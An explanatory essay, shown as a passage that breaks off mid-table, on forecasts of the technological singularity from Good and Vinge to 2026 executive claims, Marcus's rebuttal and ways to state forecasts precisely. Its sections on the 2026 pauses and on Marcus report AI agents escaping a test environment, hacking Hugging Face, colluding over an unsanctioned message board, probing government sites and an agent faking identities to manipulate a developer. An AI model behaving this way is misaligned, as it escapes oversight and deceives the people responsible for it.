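Critics sometimes make Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns more extreme than it is. *Appendix L*, by the historian Michael Bess, describes a series in which each interval is half as long as the one before. After 15 cycles, or about 27 years, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into roughly eight hours. Bess blames this absurd result on exponential trends, but growth in such a series is hyperbolic, and the rate of change becomes infinite soon afterwards. If intervals halve every decade, as Kurzweil wrote in 2001, they are about a sixth of their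 original length after 27 years.

### Whether the choice of milestones produces the trend

In 2005 Kurzweil plotted milestones on a chart with logarithmic scales. One axis showed how long ago each milestone happened, and the other showed the time until the next. The points fell close to a straight line.

A straight line on Kurzweil's chart can result from how people choose milestones. Suppose someone picks one event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfectly straight line on the chart. A Roman who chose events the same way would have got the same line, with the milestones crowding together just before Roman times. People remember recent events in more detail, so their lists tend to look like this even if history never sped up.

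Kurzweil responded by using 15 lists from different sources, so that the trend would not depend on one person's choices. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis replied that the data all came from two of his own articles. He had collected 14 of the lists and warned that two were not independent. One had reached him without dates, so he added them himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. The fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others.

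That leaves at most 12 independent lists, and Modis considered some of those weak. Twelve would be enough to show that one person's taste did not produce the trend, but they can't rule out a bias shared by all the compilers, who were looking back from about the same date. Quantities with fixed units, such as population and world output, are better evidence that history has sped up, although both stopped accelerating decades ago.

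Modis's forecasts show how hard it is to test a trend in milestones. He expected the next milestone in about 2008 or about 2033, depending on when the slowdown began, and judging the first date requires deciding whether the smartphone counts as a milestone.

### One S-curve after another

Modis also objected that all exponential growth in nature is the early part of an S-shaped logistic curve. Kurzweil accepted that growth has limits but thought they were very far away, so their disagreement was about how high those limits are.

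Early data give little indication of where a logistic curve's ceiling lies, because a curve that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling is only 1 per cent below the exponential it started on. Modis therefore tried to estimate the ceiling from the "knee", the point where growth begins to look explosive. In three examples (world population, US oil production and transistors on a chip), he put the knee at between 3 and 28 per cent of the ceiling. He concluded that growth after the knee can't exceed a factor of 100, which would limit computers to fewer than 10²⁵ operations a second, whereas Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis lowered the factor to about ten.

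This estimate is weak, partly because an exponential has no real knee, as Modis himself points out. Stretching the vertical axis is enough to move the apparent knee. His figure for population is 28 per cent if the explosion began around 1950 and 8 per cent if it began in the seventeenth century.

Later events have also weakened his oil example. When he wrote, US crude production was about half its 1970 peak. Fracking later raised it well above that peak, as we would expect from Kurzweil's third step, in which a new method starts a new curve.

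Kurzweil's main example of this is computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it kept growing through five technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. It was doubling every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil's example of computing, where growth continued through four changes of technology, is good evidence against the view that computing will stall because transistors can't shrink much further. But it covers only one field, and he chose one where growth had continued. Passenger travel also moved from horses to trains, propeller aircraft and jets, yet airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Alexander Chislenko noted that people had once been just as excited about graphs of population, then energy use, then expansion into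 space. Each time growth slowed, they moved on to another quantity. If people always switch to whatever is still accelerating, they will always find a graph that seems to lead to a singularity.

### The religious reading

Several people in the 1998 discussion noticed that the singularity resembles religious ideas about the end of the world. The novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence, which people once sought through prayer or moral discipline, and more recently through Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Brin thought such hopes often came with contempt for contemporary society.

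Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction are spreading, so humanity will destroy itself unless it quickly becomes wiser. Even if that is true, needing a singularity does not mean we will get one.

Damien Broderick, who had written a book about the singularity, which he called "the Spike", regretted that the expected dates fell so close to those of religious prophecies. He asked whether the idea was just another hope of salvation by a "God-in-the-Machine". He also quoted Sandberg's warning about one version of the singularity, a "Transcension" in which people become something more than human.

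Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version of the singularity because it is so overwhelming. People end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything beyond it, much as believers appeal to the will of God. They may also come to see it as destiny, which makes them feel helpless. This criticism is about how the idea affects people, so it could be right even if superintelligence is on its way.

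Others have used the resemblance to religion to dismiss the forecast. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the journalist John Horgan called the movement a "cult" and repeated the joke that the singularity is the "rapture of the geeks". Some believers welcome the comparison. *Accelerating Change*, on a Mormon transhumanist website, treats faster technological progress as something scripture anticipated.

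A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Many religions have stories of fire from the sky, and an asteroid did wipe out most of the dinosaurs. The resemblance matters mainly when people cite the idea's popularity as evidence. If a belief is appealing because it promises immortality, the number of people who hold it is weak evidence that it is true. Critics still have to answer the arguments about research and computing power.

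Max More, another participant in 1998, compared the singularity to Christian hopes for the end of the world and concluded that an idea with so much appeal needs careful examination. He argued separately that change would be gradual, because a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of others.

The associations can still be a good reason to avoid the word. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that "singularity" had acquired techno-utopian, almost millenarian connotations unrelated to his argument. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The change also had a practical motive, since the institute had just handed over its annual Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation with a confusingly similar name.

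### Acceleration does not tell us whether the result is good

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to ordinary people, whose needs they would meet with a trivial part of their power. He reasoned that such minds would derive from human ones and so remain part of human civilisation. The law of accelerating returns does not support this, because it concerns the speed of progress and not the goals of what progress creates.

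One of the milestone lists behind Kurzweil's chart came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, who also suggested two future milestones. In the first, people devastate other species and the environment. In the second, according to Modis, humans disappear and evolution continues without them. Boyer and Kurzweil could agree on the past milestones and still expect opposite futures.

Predictions of doom need separate support too, because a graph of rising capabilities doesn't show what AI systems will try to do. Calling either Kurzweil's followers or the people who expect disaster a cult doesn't show that their predictions are wrong.

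### What the pauses of 2026 show

"Inevitable" can mean that something will almost certainly happen given what people are likely to do, or that it would happen whatever they did. A forecaster might give superintelligence a 95 per cent chance by 2045 only because they expect no government to stop it. Superintelligence would then be inevitable only in the first sense.

In 2026 two leading AI companies deliberately slowed some of their work. In August OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for the pause, early evidence that the company's next model might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability.

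OpenAI paused training again in September, after agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company expected to need further pauses. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

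Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to improve later models. Amodei, its chief executive, has proposed that the law require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days.

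The AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
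| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months |
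| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, but the true figure would still be far below six weeks. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. Even so, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

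These figures come from the same model, so the two analyses don't confirm each other. They suggest that choices can change the date, but that the choices companies have made so far change it very little. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers those choices hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

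A company that slows down alone also risks losing its place to a competitor. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. Superintelligence could therefore be nearly inevitable from any one company's point of view, yet avoidable if all of them could reach and enforce an agreement. Believing that it is inevitable makes such an agreement harder to reach, because nobody wants to give up a lead to prevent something they think will happen anyway.

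The pauses are not evidence that such an agreement is possible. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, thinks people can't prevent it altogether, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Probability, influence and value

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Feasibility is about what people can change and desirability is about what would be good, so someone could accept either claim without the other. A person who thinks a halt is desirable but infeasible might campaign for an international treaty, while one who thinks it is feasible but undesirable would oppose the same treaty.

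A forecaster should therefore give separate estimates of how likely the event is, how far people can change that, and how likely it is to turn out well. Suppose someone makes these estimates for superintelligence:

| | Present course | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it arrives by 2045 | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of disaster if it arrives | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of both | 24% | 9% |

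On these numbers, a slowdown would cut the chance of disaster by more than half, mostly by making superintelligence safer when it came. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive by 2045 on either course, the slowdown would halve the risk, from 30 to 15 per cent. If this forecaster reported only the 80 per cent, readers might conclude that there was little point in acting.

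## What the forecasts from 1965 to 2026 said would happen

Since 1965, forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity, or for events that later writers called the singularity. They had different events in mind, so two forecasters who gave the same date may have disagreed completely about what would happen.

### The dated forecasts

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the claim was weak. A forecast of 51 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.26, only slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent, while a forecast of 90 per cent would score 0.81.

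In 1985, Solomonoff set out six future milestones, dating most of them from the one before. The critical one was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, but much more likely 2 to 25. Five or ten years after that, he expected machines that could usefully work on improving themselves and machines that could read almost any English text. A machine near the human level in fields such as mathematics would take "only a few years more". If "a few" means three, his more likely range for that machine is 1995 to 2023, and his latest date is 2048.

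AI has since reached that level in mathematics and can read almost any English text, but it did so without the general theory that Solomonoff saw as the main bottleneck. He was right, though, that a machine would have to learn the shades of meaning in English from context, as people do, because programming them all by hand would be too hard.

He dated his last milestone separately, using hardware prices. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million in 2025. If people spent $10 million a year on them from then on, he expected the community of human and artificial computer scientists to grow a hundredfold by about 2036. In an afterthought, he admitted that his 1985 price might be up to ten times too low. An error that large would by itself delay the date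 by 13 years, although he thought another error might cancel it out.

Vinge made two dated claims in 1993. The abstract of his essay says that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. In the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. The first claim is about having the means and the second is about the event happening, although *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, a page on a website about the history of information, treats the second as a refinement of the first. The first claim is very hard to test, because people might have had the means by 2023 and not used them.

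Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected AI to reach the human level by 2029 and put the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Most of the recent dates come from people who run AI companies. According to Electrek (2026), Elon Musk, the head of xAI and Tesla, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be "no later than next year" (The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*, 2026). In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that 2026 would bring systems that find novel insights and that 2027 would perhaps bring robots that do real-world tasks. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026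 that he still expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*).

| Who and when | Event predicted | Date or range | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine near the human level in chosen fields | Probably 1995 to 2023, at the latest about 2048 | Reached in mathematics |
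| Solomonoff, 1985 | Hundredfold growth in the community of human and artificial computer scientists | About 2036 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Can't be settled |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI | By 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
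| Musk, 2024 | AGI | By 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, 2025 | AI that finds novel insights | 2026 | Met |
| Altman, 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks | Perhaps 2027 | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | About 2030, perhaps 2029 | Open |

Too few of these dates have passed to say much about anyone's skill. Altman's successful forecast was also the easiest to get right, because it was narrow and looked only months ahead. By August 2026 an OpenAI model called Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

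Vinge's range has four years left, but on a generous reading his forecast could already count as correct. One of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a close link between people and computers, and a mathematician working with one of the 2026 models can solve problems that no unaided person has solved. Vinge probably meant a much closer link than a chat window, but he didn't say how close it had to be.

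### How definitions move dates

Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 shows how much the date of the singularity can depend on the threshold a forecaster chooses. In 2005 he expected that by the early 2030s, the computing power people produced each year would roughly equal the capacity of all human brains. He did not call that the singularity because he thought it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. If he had set the threshold at equality, the same forecast would have put the singularity more than ten years earlier.

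AI Impacts questions Kurzweil's choice of a billion. The number might work as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. But it is unclear why the events he expected in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough.

The event forecast for 2045 has also changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a later version in which people multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. Enough data centres could produce the machine intelligence Kurzweil described in 2005 without anyone merging with it. *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, the Los Angeles Times' review of the 2005 book, quotes a third description that is about medicine as much as AI, a "radical upgrading of our bodies' physical and mental systems".

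Kurzweil's 2029 date has a similar problem, because he has attached two different predictions to it. He bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has also said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which is far harder. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86 per cent accurate and that some independent estimates were much lower. Part of the gap may come from choices about which version of a prediction to score.

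Readers can also change a forecast's date by attaching it to a different milestone. The person who transcribed Solomonoff's essay for the web summarised it as predicting AGI "around 2022–2076", which is the range for his last milestone, machines with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. The same notes give 2001 to 2055 for machines near the human level in particular fields.

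The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey. In 2023 AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues (2024). Two of the questions were:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** when will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? The median answer was 2047.
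- **Full automation of labour:** when will every occupation be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers? The median answer was 2116.

In both cases, the survey told people to consider what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job better and more cheaply. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents predicted it would come 69 years later.

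One possible reason for the gap is that "task" suggests something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests a whole person at work. The researchers also answered the question about full automation after giving dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and trying to name one of the last jobs to be automated. This may have led them to think about the hardest cases. We can't tell from either explanation which date to believe, and someone who quotes only one date can make the same profession look confident or sceptical.

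The survey produced both median dates, 2047 and 2116, before the first reasoning models appeared. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164, so they fell by 13 and 48 years within twelve months. By early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave even odds of general AI by about 2031. Their definition included a two-hour Turing test and a robot that could assemble a model car, so part of the difference from the survey is again that people were forecasting different things.

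### Five claims that it has begun or is close

In 2025 and 2026, three of the best-known people in AI said that the singularity had started or was near.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) explains that people in AI use "takeoff" to mean the moment AI begins to improve itself. But Altman wrote that AI was not yet rewriting its own code without people, and called the help it gave researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He never defined the singularity, but described it as wonders becoming routine and said it would happen "bit by bit".

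Altman also called progress an exponential, "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is a fair description of an exponential, but it doesn't fit with having passed an event horizon. A quantity that doubles every year rises 1,024-fold over any ten years, whether someone starts counting in 2020 or 2030, so the curve has no special point that could show anyone has passed a horizon. On a kinder reading, the metaphor would fit Altman's remark that life so far is less weird than it seems it should be, because a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the horizon. Even then, Altman doesn't say what people can no longer undo.

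Its description of the 2030s is also hard to test, because almost any decade would fit it. In the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", yet in other very important ways they are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time.

In January 2026 Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He described it as a point of no return, similar to an event horizon, at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. This is more of a definition than Altman's, but its two conditions imply different dates. AI had already been growing exponentially for years, so exponential growth is no reason to choose January 2026. At Davos that same month, Musk said that AI smarter than any human was still up to two years away, so if the singularity requires AI to surpass people, by his own estimate the world had not yet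 entered it.

By February, Musk was calling a social network on which AI agents talked to one another the "beginning" of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In July, he wrote "We are in the Singularity". These statements are consistent if the singularity is a period that was just starting in January. On that reading, it could begin without any AI surpassing any human.

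Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying we stand in the "foothills of the singularity". When asked about it afterwards, he said that "singularity", at least in his interpretation, "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). He felt that 2026 was the beginning because agents and coding tools were starting to work properly. He told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he had chosen them to make governments and economists prepare more urgently.

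He is the only one of the three who said what the word meant. But his answer would be true in any year, and it leaves open where the foothills end. His forecast of AGI around 2030 and his account of AI research at the time are much more informative. He called the state of that research "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making engineers more productive but no system yet improving on its own.

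In a podcast interview released on 25 July 2026, Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity". The interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He added that he and his colleagues had once discussed this moment at lunch, "in a very not-serious way". He didn't define the term, so reporters supplied their own definitions in two articles published on 27 July. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) defined it as the point at which AI can improve itself, while *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defined it as AI that surpasses humans. There was much better evidence that AI could improve itself than that it surpassed humans.

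The latest statement came on 6 December, when Altman said in an interview for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that "the SF crowd" (people in San Francisco) were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) defined this as the point where change driven by AI outruns people's ability to follow it. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) defined it as AI advancing so fast that it escapes human control and comprehension, and noted that it has no agreed threshold.

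In December, Altman predicted that the next generation of models, given a lot of computing power, would invent things that were impossible before, from new chips to perhaps space elevators. He said the order of the inventions was unpredictable but the trend was certain. He also expects society to become much richer, though measured output may fall because AI will make things so cheap. If so, growth figures would not be evidence for or against that forecast. His prediction that the common cold will disappear is easier to check, although he gave no date.

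Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. An exponential has no threshold, so nobody has to argue about whether it has arrived. The description is also testable, since it would be wrong if doubling times kept shrinking. But it leaves unclear which quantity is growing, and a reader could still take it to mean that growth will continue forever.

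### Whether Altman's last two statements can both be true

Altman said in June 2025 that the world was past the event horizon, in July 2026 that it was in the singularity, and in December 2026 that it was on the eve of the singularity. The last statement places the world at an earlier stage than the first two.

The last two can both be true only if he meant different things by "singularity", because something that began four months earlier and never stopped can't also be about to begin. In July he seems to have meant a period in which AI can do what he and his colleagues once only joked about. In December he may have meant what comes next, such as discoveries that arrive faster than people can absorb them, or AI that improves itself with almost no human help.

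The December interview gives some support to that reading. Altman treated starting full recursive self-improvement as still in the future, and he was not confident that it would go well for people. He wanted shared limits on how fast and how far it may go, and he wanted AI to stay close enough to human intelligence that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". That second limit makes sense only if the world has not yet passed Vinge's prediction horizon.

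He may also have been speaking loosely both times. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript of the December interview, a host talks of the singularity as having already arrived, and Altman does not object and goes on to ask how we are supposed to live through it. The same conversation therefore describes the singularity as both present and still to come. The change from "in" to "on the eve" does not show that AI progress had slowed or that OpenAI had changed its forecast.

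### Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered the July statements in an essay, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that, as far as he knows, none of these executives had defined the term. This is true of Altman but a little unfair to Hassabis, who had given a definition, though an empty one, and to Musk, who had at least described a point of no return. Marcus then tries several definitions and concludes that we have not reached the singularity under any of them.

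Marcus argues that if the singularity had arrived, employers would not be boasting of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehiring people. The rehiring is evidence that AI could not yet do all of those jobs at an acceptable cost. But this tests how far AI has replaced workers, and hiring also depends on budgets, customers and the economy. AI could be improving itself very fast inside a few companies while employers elsewhere hired more people.

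Marcus says that we have not reached the age of abundance that Musk and others promise. US data up to the third quarter of 2026 support this claim, since productivity and pay grew only at ordinary rates.

Another definition of the singularity is technological growth that accelerates beyond human control. Marcus argues that we can still switch AI off if we want to, and that greed is the main reason we don't. He calls the Hugging Face attack a drill because a person at OpenAI launched the test and a physical firewall would have stopped it.

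Later events support Marcus's main point. OpenAI shut down the models responsible and later paused frontier training twice. But "drill" understates what happened, because nobody had planned it. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that, in an unusually permissive test, an Anthropic agent had created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code.

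Companies sometimes lost control of what particular agents did, but they could still stop them. AI stays on partly because of greed and partly because switching it off everywhere would take an agreement that rivals have not reached.

Marcus takes one definition of the singularity, merging with machines, from an interview with Kurzweil. In it, people use brain-computer interfaces to become much smarter. Nobody has done this as of 2026, but Kurzweil expects it in 2045, so its absence is not evidence against his forecast. It is evidence only against people who use Kurzweil's word to describe the present.

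Marcus doubts that we have reached a point where nobody can see ahead, but offers little argument. The evidence is mixed. METR's time horizons kept growing exponentially at a fairly steady rate in 2026, although one analysis had expected a slowdown. Altman said in December that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, but one person's doubt is weak evidence about what others could predict, especially since he called the overall trend certain in the same interview.

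Marcus's last test is whether we have built Good's ultraintelligent machine, an idea he finds laughable. He lists ten things such an AI should be able to do, taken from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counts at most two that AI could do at the time.

That count is from the summer, and AI has since gone further in some fields. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Marcus's conclusion still holds, because Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so one clear exception is enough to show that AI has not met it. There are several exceptions, such as research debugging tasks that GPT-6 still fails. But the test is a poor measure of how close AI is, because AI could far surpass people at 95 per cent of intellectual work, with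 enormous consequences, and still fail it.

Marcus is right about almost every definition he tries, but he leaves out the ones that AI comes closest to meeting. He doesn't test the definition Axios gave in August, that AI already speeds up the building of better AI. Hassabis's "foothills" claim is safer, as Marcus says, but mainly because it is so hard to contradict.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, the Sydney academics Riemer and Peter (2026) attribute to Vinge a "precise meaning" of the term, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They find that today's AI does neither. Vinge's own definition was broader, since it also included people with enhanced brains.

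On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter point out that a finished model can't change its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model that attacked Hugging Face had the same weights afterwards. This is true of such models, but the machine Good described designs a better machine and need not change itself. A model with fixed weights can write the code, run the experiments and produce the data for its successor. Their better argument is that people still start and direct the training, though even that was becoming less true at Anthropic by August.

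They argue that the intelligence of people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so asking which is smarter makes no sense. If they are right, "AI has surpassed us" is too vague to be true or false. That is a good reason to reject Altman's claim as unclear, but not as false.

Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used a different test, which requires AI to escape its makers' control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The models at Hugging Face met only the first condition, and only briefly, because they were still pursuing a task that people had given them. Jackson's test is about independence, which is separate from intelligence, so a superintelligence that always did what people asked would fail it.

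### Scoring the definitions

These scores use evidence up to early December 2026. "Partly met" means some of what the definition requires has happened, and "untestable" means nobody has said what would count against it.

| Definition | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the building of better AI | Met | METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI |
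| AI improves AI with minimal human guidance | Partly met | AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August |
| Accelerating change in technology and society (Kurzweil) | Partly met | AI time horizons double faster than they did, but economic growth is ordinary |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Not met | The loop still needs more people and chips from outside |
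| Superintelligence (Vinge and Bostrom) | Not met | AI surpasses the best people at some intellectual tasks but not most |
| Technology beyond human control | Not met | Companies stopped the agents that escaped and paused training |
| People merge with machines (Kurzweil) | Not met | Nobody has used an interface to become much smarter |
| Material abundance (Kurzweil and Musk) | Not met | Pay and output per hour are rising slowly |
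| Infinite progress | Not met | Every quantity that anyone has measured is finite |
| Nobody can predict what comes next (Vinge) | Untestable as usually stated | It names no questions, period or measure of accuracy |
| "The era that we're in" (Hassabis) | Untestable | It would be true in any year |

The score for superintelligence is the most debatable because it depends on which skills count. AI has solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians couldn't solve for decades, so someone who cared mainly about mathematics might call superintelligence partly achieved. It would seem further off if physical skill were included, since robots still fail at most household tasks.

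"Met" in the top row is also less dramatic than it sounds. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, so a similar definition would have put the singularity well before the first language model. The share of the work that AI does is new in 2026, but that share isn't part of the definition.

Altman's July statement was therefore true, partly true, false or impossible to judge, depending on which row he meant. The evidence was available to anyone, but he had not said which claim he was making.

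## How to state a forecast without the word

A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity of Altman's statements by describing what will happen and leaving the word out.

Yudkowsky described the method in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it. His example is an argument about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. Once they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate, and Barry says that nobody has the experience of hearing it. Both are right, so they no longer disagree.

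The method can also uncover disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that if you asked a group of futurists whether we would have artificial intelligence within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using words like "computers" or "think", they might find they disagreed.

He warns against inventing a new word for the old idea. *Rationalist Taboo* describes a similar procedure in philosophy, called "unpacking", which requires people to expand a doubtful term rather than swap it for a synonym. A forecaster who replaces "the singularity" with "takeoff" still has to say what they expect to happen.

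### What to put in its place

The table lists nine things to state in a forecast, with one example filled in. The example uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project put at 161 in August 2026 and rising by 15 points a year.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| Measure | Points gained in 12 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
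| Curve and range | The yearly gain climbs from 15 points to 150, then levels off |
| Threshold | A gain of 150 points in 12 months |
| Cause | AI does all the research at the leading company |
| Who or what is affected | The best publicly available model |
| Time window | By 31 December 2035 |
| Expected consequences | A rival six months behind trails by about 75 points, compared with 7.5 now |
| What would show it false | No such gain by that date, or a gain that comes mostly from extra chips |

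The last row covers two kinds of failure. If the gain comes from extra chips, the forecaster was right about the pace but wrong about the cause, and deserves only partial credit.

The measure usually needs the most care. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected AI to reach a time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, at 50 per cent success on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 per cent success, the researcher expected a time horizon of hours or days. So "AI will have a time horizon of a year" could be true at 50 per cent success and false at 90 per cent.

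Stating the quantity and the range of the curve guards against applying a trend in one quantity to another without justification. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. To fill in the table, he would have had to justify using coal tonnage as a measure of thought.

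Some forecasters deliberately leave the cause open. In 1983, Vinge wrote that the technical route to the singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important". This is legitimate, but it makes the forecast harder to update because evidence against any one route counts for less.

A forecaster should also say whose estimate a date is and which statistic it represents. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, a post by the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely date with its new median and presented dates based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely date very prominently. The most likely date and the median can be far apart, and they differed by about nine years in the Reddit user's altered version of the *AI 2027* simulation.

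### Two people who both say 20 per cent

Suppose Ana and Ben each give a 20 per cent chance to "the singularity by 2035". When they stop using the word, both turn out to mean that AI does all AI research, AI progress becomes ten times as fast as in 2026, and world output grows by more than 30 per cent in a year.

| Step, by the end of 2035 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | 80% | 25% |
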